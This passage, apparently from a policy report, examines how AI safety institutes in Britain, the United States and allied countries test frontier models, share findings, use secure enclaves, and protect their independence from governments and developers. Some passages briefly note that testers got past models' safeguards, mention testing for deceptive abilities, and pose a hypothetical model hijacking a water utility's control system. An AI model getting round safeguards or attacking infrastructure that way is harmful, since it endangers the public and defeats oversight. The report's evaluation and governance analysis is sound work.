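The American and British cyber tests also differed on which model was ahead. In the American test, the new model solved 32.5% of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. In the British test, the new model led by 36% to 29% on "apprentice" level challenges. Neither gap is strong evidence that one model is better, but a government that saw only one set of results might have drawn the wrong conclusion. But both institutes found that they could get past the safeguards in most cases.

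In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cyber and software but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). Their cooperation survived the change of American administration, and in July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 attack-building tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Such a test is politically easier to share because it exposes no American company's secrets and both governments want to know what Chinese models can do.

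The institutes can avoid passing results to each other if developers deal with both directly. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let both test their models before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The institutes then don't need a developer's consent to share results with each other, but each gets only what the developer and its government allow. In September 2026 UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, although its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

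### The international network

The network that the institutes formed in 2024 was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. It still has its ten original members. Their main joint work has been a series of testing exercises, which focus much more on how to test models than on how dangerous any particular model is.

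For the first exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights, on three public tests, including one of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore at first got 89.9% on the mathematics test, while the Americans got 96.4%. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

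On a reading test, the American and British scores differed by more than nine points, mainly because the Americans had put more effort into their instructions to the model. This matters for Thurnherr's framework because a score alone is the safest thing to share, but another institute can't interpret it properly without the methods, which are more sensitive.

Singapore and Japan published the results of a second exercise in February 2025, on how safely models behave in different languages (Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025)). A third exercise followed in July with every member except the United States, and tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

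Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Some tasks openly asked an agent to do something harmful. Others looked innocent but contained a trap, such as a password in one of the messages the agent was asked to post online. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful request or handle the innocent-looking one safely. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks. Members translated the material into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, and checked the results, and few institutes could have found speakers of all these languages in their own countries.

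According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better of the two agents passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the other about 35%. Pass rates reached 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, though the models and tasks were different. The institutes also used two other models to mark the agents' work. The models' marks differed from those of human markers on 23% and 28% of tasks, usually because they were too lenient.

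UK AISI led the part on cyber-attacks, and Australia and the EU AI Office helped run the tests. They found that doubling the amount of text agents could write, from 2.5 million to five million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly improved their success. The agents had also met faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some scores may understate the agents' abilities.

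Singapore and South Korea followed this up by testing whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They agreed on the criteria and the main features of the agent, but each built its own test environment to see whether that changed the findings (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)). Using separate environments is a sensible precaution against what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture", in which institutes share so much that they all repeat the same mistake.

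In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian paper for the network on what evaluators should disclose. The Canadian paper favours being as transparent as possible about aims and methods, while withholding test questions about weapons and details of jailbreaks.

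Nearly everything the network is known to have shared belongs in Thurnherr's first category or the safer part of the second. None of its published exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model, and the reports on the third exercise replaced the models' names with letters. The network has made its members better at testing, but there is little public evidence that it has warned any of them of a danger they didn't already know about.

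### Close allies and the wider network

Fewer people can leak a secret if an institute shares it with only one ally. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, telling all nine other members raises the risk from 2% to about 17%. In practice the risks are unequal, and one institute with poor computer security could be more dangerous than the other eight together. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence and can protect such material.

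Sharing information through Five Eyes channels would leave out most of the network. Only four of its members, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, belong to the Five Eyes partnership. Britain and Canada renewed their cooperation on AI security in October 2026, and their statement provides for "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU AI Office cannot use those channels.

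Britain has been adding other partners. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In May it signed a memorandum with Australia on sharing information about frontier models' abilities and possibly exchanging staff (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). UK AISI can share its own methods and findings with these partners, but it needs American consent to share American secrets. These partners also cannot replace its access to American models.

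The EU AI Office, a member that enforces the law, took part in the 2025 cyber tests without any obvious difficulty, but those used public tests and openly available models. A confidential finding would be harder to share. If UK AISI told the AI Office that a developer had concealed a fault, the Office could promise not to use that information as evidence. But it would still know about the fault, and could demand the same facts from the developer under its own powers. The developer would then have good reason to tell UK AISI less.

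Competition authorities also need to share information when several of them examine the same merger. They commonly ask the companies for a waiver, which is written permission to exchange confidential documents. Companies often agree because they want quick and consistent decisions. AI developers might sign waivers to avoid repeating tests, but they probably wouldn't sign them for findings that could lead to a fine.

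Regulators are also less free to share information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect companies' secrets. It allows the Commission to exchange information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under confidentiality agreements, but it is unclear whether that term covers UK AISI or CAISI, which are not regulators.

A member institute inside a security service can receive other countries' secrets more easily because it already has cleared staff and secure systems. But a partner may hesitate to tell it about an unrepaired software flaw that the service could use for spying, and may get little information in return because the service's own findings are usually classified. France's institute, which has links to a security body but not to a spy agency, contributed to the network's exercises on the same terms as the civilian institutes, though those exercises involved no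 state secrets.

### Testing without exchanging secrets

Institutes could avoid some of these difficulties if they could run a test without sharing the questions or the model. CAISI has announced the aims of its 2026 research with OpenMined on this problem but no test results, so OpenMined's earlier secure-enclave trial with UK AISI and Anthropic is still the best guide to how its software, PySyft, would work in practice.

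*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial. Anthropic and UK AISI each set up a server with its confidential material and a fake copy in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using only the fakes. Both organisations then read the program, agreed who would receive the results, and signed their approval. Once they had checked the hardware's signed record of the software in the enclave, their servers sent the enclave the encrypted model and questions. After the test, the researcher received the results and the enclave shut down, which erased everything left inside.

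| Material | What the developer sees | What the institute sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Everything | Nothing |
| Model's internal design | Everything | Everything in the trial; OpenMined is working on ways to hide it |
| Questions and answers | A fake copy | Everything |
| Test program | Everything | Everything |
| Results | Whatever both sides agreed | Whatever both sides agreed |

Both sides still have to trust the companies that make the chips and whoever checks the hardware's signed record. They also have to read the program carefully, because a badly written one could copy the secret questions into the results. Larger models run on many chips at once, and an outsider might learn something from the timing of the signals between the chips.

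The institute also has to trust that the developer supplied the same model it will release to the public, because the enclave can prove which program ran but not whether the two models match. The developer could provide a digital fingerprint of the weights for an inspector to compare with the released version later, but the inspector would need the authority to do so.

The trial used stand-ins for the two organisations' secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced UK AISI's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds to move the material and run the program. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test and carry it out this way, but not that the method works for a frontier model or would satisfy security officials.

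If it does work at that scale, Singapore could run its private questions on a model that the developer had offered only to UK AISI, provided the developer agreed. The score might still be sensitive, so the institutes would have to agree beforehand who could see it. An enclave would not have helped Britain much in September 2026. It could have kept Britain from obtaining the new American models' weights, but UK AISI would still have learned what the models could do before American officials had finished securing their own systems.

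## Independence from government, companies and security agencies

When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI, the institute could still publish its findings, but it had less to test. An institute can be independent in some parts of its work but not others, so calling it "independent" means little without saying whom it is independent of and in which parts of its work.

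### Five kinds of independence

An institute has legal independence if a law fixes its existence and duties, so that a minister cannot close or redirect it alone. It has financial independence if nobody affected by its findings can cut its resources in response. Staffing independence means it chooses people on merit and outsiders cannot remove them for their conclusions. Operational independence means it decides which models to test, how and when, and can carry out the tests. Editorial independence means it decides what to conclude and what to publish without approval from those affected.

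Governments, developers and security agencies can each limit all five.

| Kind | How a government can limit it | How a developer can limit it | How a security agency can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Rename, redirect or close the institute | Lobby for a narrow mandate | Lobby to take over a subject, such as cyber testing |
| Financial | Freeze or cut the budget | Withdraw free computing or engineers' time | Withdraw specialists or secure rooms |
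| Staffing | Remove the director | Hire the best testers away | Refuse or revoke clearances |
| Operational | Choose which models to test | Refuse access | Withhold the secrets a test requires |
| Editorial | Halt publication | Insist on a contract that requires its consent | Classify the results |

UK AISI has no founding law, but it published an embarrassing account of its own testing accident. White House officials could halt CAISI's reports even though its money comes from Congress and none comes from the companies it tests.

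A security agency can put pressure on an institute without changing its budget or legal status. If the agency revokes a tester's clearance, the tester keeps the job but can no longer do classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. An institute with three cleared biologists could therefore lose a third of its capacity for classified biology when one clearance is revoked, with little chance of appeal. The best protection is to keep most tests unclassified, so that the institute needs the agency's consent only for the rest.

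### Impartiality and accountability

An institute is independent to the extent that others cannot put pressure on it, and impartial if it applies the same standard to every developer and reports the result whether or not it is favourable. An independent institute can still be biased. If all its testers came from one company, they might judge that company's models leniently without anyone asking them to. And a civil servant who takes orders about which model to test can still grade its answers honestly.

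Some of CAISI's supporters value its independence partly because they like its conclusions. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and, as far as possible, publish its research. He praised its reports for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Such support is useful, but CAISI might lose it by reporting that an American model was less secure than a Chinese one.

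An accountable institute has to explain its work to someone who can criticise it or change its mandate. On 7 September 2026 the minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the one at UK AISI. On the same day the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute, but nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months, and MPs heard the minister's account before they could question the people who ran the test.

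Neither the statement nor the letter threatened UK AISI's independence. Accountability differs from control mostly in timing. A committee can hold the institute to account by questioning its director about a finished report, but a minister who must approve the report beforehand controls the institute.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days later. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which an unnamed official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman announced that the department had selected Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the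 first Trump administration.

The reason for Burns's removal is less certain than the removal itself. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times attributes a similar explanation to "some officials". None of these accounts names an official who confirmed it.

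Fall stayed for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on the record to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 20 July. An unnamed official added that the appointment had always been temporary. However, the spokesman in April had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit in the statement Mitchell quotes. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in early November CAISI still had none.

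On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Reuters summary carried by CNA identifies the sources only as a White House official and a senior Commerce official. The White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI. If that is right, the White House has shared control of CAISI since about the time of Burns's removal, and the October plan extended an existing arrangement.

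The Associated Press published another account on 8 November from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not mention the three transfers, so it may describe the same plan at a later stage or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

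If the anonymous accounts are right, the informality is itself a problem, because CAISI still formally belongs to the Commerce Department. A congressional committee that wanted to know why CAISI had dropped a test would summon the commerce secretary, who might not have given the instruction.

CAISI has few resources with which to resist pressure. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's because its figure for CAISI, about $15 million, includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

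### Two readings of the move towards the White House

Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might be politicising decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such policy to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others, unnamed in the story, thought closeness to President Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

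The hope for more influence has some basis, since CAISI's findings apparently had little effect when the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Transformer describes the restrictions as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, including the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former AI czar. An official with an office in the White House would at least have had a better chance of showing those people the test results.

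The case for more money is weaker. Kratsios told a House hearing in July, before any report of a plan to move CAISI's officials, that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". Congress sets the budget, which the Associated Press still reported as $10 million in November.

The critics can cite the removal of Burns and the summer's halt to publication, which suggest that the White House could decide who led CAISI and when it published. None of the reports describes anyone changing a test result, so that part of the criticism remains a fear about the future.

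CAISI could make tampering easier to detect by filing its test plans and raw scores with the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, before it briefs the White House. If a published score later differed from the filed one, someone would have to explain why. This would cost very little and would protect the scores, though not the decision to publish them.

### Dependence on developers

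Developers do not fund CAISI or UK AISI, but they supply much of what a pre-deployment evaluation requires, including the model and the engineers who can explain odd results. A director who hopes to receive a company's next model has a reason to soften a report about its current one, even if the company never threatens to withhold access.

A government institute is still in a stronger position than a private evaluator. Developers can limit private firms' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out, whereas a company that shuts out a government body may face political trouble. But private testing can weaken the government's position, because a developer with a favourable private report has less need for one from CAISI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if developers are also encouraged to build their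 own evaluation teams or hire outside firms.

**Recruitment.** The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Kratsios told the House hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That would bring in current knowledge, but recruits who expect to return to industry in two years have a reason to stay on good terms with potential employers.

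American conflict-of-interest law covers part of this problem. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics rules also generally bar new employees for a year from matters that involve a former employer, unless their agency makes an exception.

Suppose CAISI has six people who can run its hardest cyber test. Two left OpenAI within the past year, and a third still owns shares in Anthropic. Under the rules, four can test an OpenAI model and five can test an Anthropic one. The rules are workable, but they can exclude a large share of a small institute's testers. They also don't cover a tester who has no shares or job offer but hopes to get an offer.

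A conflict rule would have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic for a time and would have applied equally to recent staff of OpenAI or Google. CAISI deals with only a handful of major developers, so a director cannot easily stay out of decisions about one of them, but a deputy could have handled those decisions. If the Post's account is right, the White House instead excluded Burns because the government was feuding with Anthropic. Excluding someone for that reason does little for impartiality, and it gives other researchers reason to think that a government job may depend on which company is in favour.

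An access agreement can restrict what an institute publishes, and the exact wording matters a great deal. A clause is fairly harmless if it gives the developer ten working days to point out trade secrets and leaves the final decision to the institute. If the developer must consent to publication, it can suppress a bad result by not replying. A clause that lets the developer comment on the draft falls between these two, because an institute that wants to keep its access may accept more comments than it should.

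Universities face a similar problem when companies sponsor their research. Many accept a delay of a month or two so that the sponsor can remove confidential information or apply for a patent, but refuse to give the sponsor a veto over the conclusions. An AI safety institute could use the same rule and publish the clause that sets it out, even if the rest of the agreement stayed secret. Readers of a favourable report would then know whether the institute had been free to publish criticism.

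When OpenAI called in June for a stronger CAISI, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests and had relationships with leading companies.

A company might support its evaluator because the tests help it fix faults, because government testing reassures customers, or because it expects the alternative to be worse. In June, one alternative was a larger role for security officials, who analysts thought might slow releases. State laws are another alternative. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a firm legal basis and, for at least three years, overridden state rules on how companies build models.

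OpenAI's support therefore shows that the company did not expect CAISI to do it much harm, not that CAISI had gone easy on it. A better test is whether a developer keeps cooperating after a damaging report. UK AISI passes this test with OpenAI, because it publicly reported a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and later tested GPT-6 Astra before release. CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model since June, so its relationship with OpenAI cannot be tested in the same way.

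### UK AISI inside the Cabinet Office

UK AISI has never been legally separate from its ministry. In its trends report, it described itself as a research organisation within DSIT. On 22 July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates policy across government.

The institute has a new conflict of interest as a result. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the department also took over AI strategy and responsibility for spreading AI across the civil service. If UK AISI found a dangerous flaw in a model that the Cabinet Office had just bought for thousands of officials, publishing the finding would embarrass its own department.

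Like CAISI's leaders, UK AISI has moved closer to the head of government. But the British government announced the change publicly and moved the whole institute at once, and UK AISI kept publishing. Its links with the Prime Minister were already strong, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Transformer counts such links among the reasons UK AISI seems to have more influence than CAISI. Such links also mean the same person may recommend a policy and help judge the evidence for it.

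Even an openly announced move can drive staff away and cost money. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up, before counting lost productivity. The departures could matter more than the money for an institute that depends on a few scarce specialists.

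The previous government planned to give UK AISI more distance from ministers. In 2024 it told technology companies that a forthcoming bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Ministers fund and oversee such a body but do not run it from day to day.

The commitment then faded. In March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark answered a question about regulatory powers for the institute by saying the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament. Four months later she answered a question about statutory powers by pointing to existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The promised bill had not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq, and UK AISI apparently still has no statute of its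 own. Parliament could give it one without making it a regulator, because a law can protect an institute's leadership and reports without giving it the power to issue fines.

General civil service law offers UK AISI's staff some protection. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to fill most posts on merit after open competition. Under the civil service code, which the act also requires, officials must give ministers honest advice based on evidence, but the code does not entitle them to publish that advice when a minister objects.

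### What a founding law can fix

CAISI has no founding law either. Congress has funded it but never formally authorised it, FedScoop reported. Transformer argues that a law would help to protect CAISI from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would provide one, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0. By mid-September, neither this bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a vote in December on a combined bill.

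A law could give the director a fixed term, require the institute to publish, and give it its own line in the budget. Older public bodies show how much each of these measures protects independence.

US law gives the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures employment and prices, a four-year term but does not limit the president's power to end it early. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak job figures. The head of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes economic forecasts, has stronger protection because the Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss them.

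The OBR also has a legal duty to publish forecasts. Even so, in September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, although the OBR had offered to produce one. Parliament closed this gap in 2024 with a law that lets the OBR publish an assessment of major measures on its own initiative. A similar gap in an AI institute's founding law might let a government avoid an awkward report by never requesting the test.

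Budget protection is the weakest of the three. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise the US Congress on science. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed even though the law was still in place. American bills usually authorise a sum that Congress must then provide through separate legislation. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, and Obernolte has said the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. A rival bill, H.R. 8516, would create the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

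A strong founding law would have changed some of what happened to CAISI in 2026. Burns could have kept the job if the law had required a serious, stated reason for dismissal, although American presidents have challenged such limits in court. A duty to publish within 90 days of a model's release would have forced officials to justify the halt to CAISI's reports, though they could still have classified some of the findings. The law could also have set a deadline for nominating a new director. It would have done little about the informal reporting line, because no statute can stop a White House official from calling a scientist to ask for a result.

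The law that founds an institute can also limit its independence. H.R. 8516 defines CAISI's purpose as ensuring "continued United States leadership" in AI research and evaluation. A future director could cite those words to justify publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models while withholding those of American models. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a secondary summary, H.R. 9363 would shield information that companies share from public disclosure and from use by regulators. That could encourage developers to cooperate, but it would also put the firewall between CAISI and regulators into law. The House Science Committee's text would have the under secretary set up the centre, and both the under secretary and the commerce secretary owe their posts to the president.

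The strongest case for a statute is that it makes interference visible. An administration that could otherwise redirect an institute by quietly telling its staff to report to someone else may have to ask Congress for an amendment or openly break the law.

### Independence and usefulness to ministers

Ministers often want advice that is fast and private. Suppose a government must decide by tomorrow whether to restrict a model, and the institute is halfway through its tests. The director thinks there is a 60% chance that the model can disable a hospital's network. The minister needs to hear that estimate tonight, along with the reasons it might be wrong. If the director might publish it next week, the minister may prefer to ask someone who will keep the advice private.

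Frequent private contact with ministers lets an institute influence a decision before it is made, but the same contact gives ministers early warning of findings they may want to suppress.

Ministers also benefit from an institute that they cannot control, because a finding they could have rewritten does little to persuade the public that a model is safe, or foreign allies that it is dangerous. When Kwasi Kwarteng, then British chancellor, announced his budget plans in 2022 without an independent forecast, its absence helped alarm investors. Publishing a forecast might have shown that the plans were unaffordable, but leaving it out did not reassure anyone.

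An institute can reduce the conflict by separating its measurements from its advice. One group would run the tests and publish the results on a fixed timetable, except for dangerous details, and another would advise ministers in confidence on what the results might mean for a decision. UK AISI would then need someone other than Leung to approve the published reports, because an adviser who has already told the Prime Minister that a model is harmless has a reason to prefer results that support that advice.

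The fixed publication timetable matters most when the results are awkward. In November Prime Minister Burnham asked UK AISI to publish its letter warning him about the pace of AI progress, so the public will see that advice because he was willing to share it. A rule requiring publication of the underlying evidence within, say, 60 days would also let the public see the evidence behind advice he would have preferred to keep private.

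## Proposed institutions tested on one case

A good way to compare the new institutions that politicians, companies and researchers proposed in 2026 is to ask how each would handle a danger that testers discover four weeks before a model's release. Such a case tests every part of an institute's design at once. A rule that makes an institute publish its evidence within 60 days, for example, would do little about that danger.

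Suppose testers give an unreleased model a replica of a water company's control system, and the model takes over the pumps in six of ten attempts. Under a classified threshold, that counts as a serious threat to critical infrastructure. The developer plans to release the model in four weeks. It disputes the result, arguing that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards and that engineers in a real control room would have noticed the attack. Utilities in Britain, Germany and Japan use the same equipment.

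Under today's arrangements, the outcome would be roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Who learns of the finding | Who can check it | Who can act | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI, if it has access; then the developer and ministers | UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | The developer; ministers can only press it | Whatever UK AISI publishes, probably after release |
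| United States | The NSA and other cleared agencies; the developer in part | Cleared officials | The developer; the government might restrict exports | Probably nothing |
| European Union | The EU AI Office, if the developer shares the finding or the Office demands it | The Office and experts it appoints | The Office, if the AI Act already applies to the model | Little, because the Office must protect company secrets |

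### An industry-funded standards body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The brokers pay for much of this supervision, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar American-led body for frontier AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan also based on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

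Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

The body would have four weeks left before release only if it found the danger to the water system within two days of receiving the model. UK AISI's quickest tests took one to two weeks, so the body would more realistically have 16 to 23 days left. The developer could still release the model in the voluntary phase. In the compulsory phase, the body could keep it off the American market, and the developer would want somewhere to appeal. Brokers can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court, but this can take more than a year.

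Nguyen and colleagues think a body like this could work if its designers settle five open questions first.

| Open question | Why it matters in the water case | What Nguyen and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies that fund the body could press it to accept the developer's objections | Industry pays for shared testing tools; only neutral money pays for writing the standards |
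| National security | The finding is a secret that foreign spies would want | A small cleared group advises on test design but does not write the tests |
| Legitimacy | Allied governments may not trust a verdict from an American industry body | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
| Access and talent | The developer could refuse a second test, and few people could run one | Agreements that tie several years of funding to model access; careers for evaluators |
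| Measurement | Nobody has established how much danger six successes in ten represents | Certify developers' processes and monitoring instead of single scores; call early results provisional |

They also want three levels of disclosure. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the details of a dangerous ability. In the water case, the developer would at least learn what kind of test its model had failed. A Japanese utility would see the rating but wouldn't learn which equipment to protect. Giving Japan's government a seat on the board would not change that unless its representative could also receive American secrets.

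The body would ease the shortage of money and skilled testers, because developers have plenty of both, but it would make evaluators more dependent on them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by giving public members a majority on its board, though they can have conflicts of interest too.

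Google would help pay for the body that tested its models. It would probably prefer one predictable review to separate demands from the NSA, Congress and the states, and it could absorb the cost more easily than a small competitor. The three authors are better placed than Google to criticise the plan, although Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi used to be NIST's chief AI adviser, and the plan would affect both agencies.

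### Research centres as outside assessors

The developer in the water case wants someone else to repeat the test, but that person needs a security clearance. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors for the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centres for government agencies under long-term agreements. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, and the Federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

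An assessor could repeat the water test with the safeguards switched on, which would answer the developer's first objection. It could also make more attempts, which would reduce the chance of a wrong result. Suppose the secret threshold is success in half of all attempts, and the model's true success rate is 40%. The model would still reach the threshold in about 37% of tests with ten attempts, but in only about 3% of tests with 100 attempts. Working out how likely such an error was requires knowing the threshold, which a cleared assessor can see and the developer cannot.

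Cleared agencies would still make the final decision after the assessor's review, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud computing services. The NSA could therefore treat the model as covered even if the assessor found the NSA's result unreliable. No one in this design could stop the release, because under the order the government only asks developers for early access to covered models. The review would also take time, though the Federation considers this manageable. If it took ten days, the government and the developer would have 18 left to agree on a remedy.

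The Federation also proposes publishing criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive covered models early, which would help utilities more. No public criteria exist yet. Under the proposal, NIST would base them on what an organisation does. An American water company could then check whether it qualified and, if it did, use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers could. A German water company could qualify only if NIST admitted foreign partners.

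This design eases the conflict between keeping a test secret and letting someone check it. It also makes evaluation more dependent on the security agencies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The NSA sponsors one of the four suggested centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be a poor choice to review the NSA's work.

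A centre with a civilian sponsor would have less reason to please the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one under the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. A new laboratory would need time to obtain clearances and secure rooms, however. The Federation builds no models and would not run the tests itself, while the centres would gain work and influence from both proposals.

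### A legal basis for CAISI

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI would continue its voluntary work on guidelines and evaluations, and also certify private auditors to examine, twice a year, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

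The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The bill to codify CAISI, H.R. 9363, authorises only $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered amendments to raise this to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right figures. The audits went into the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

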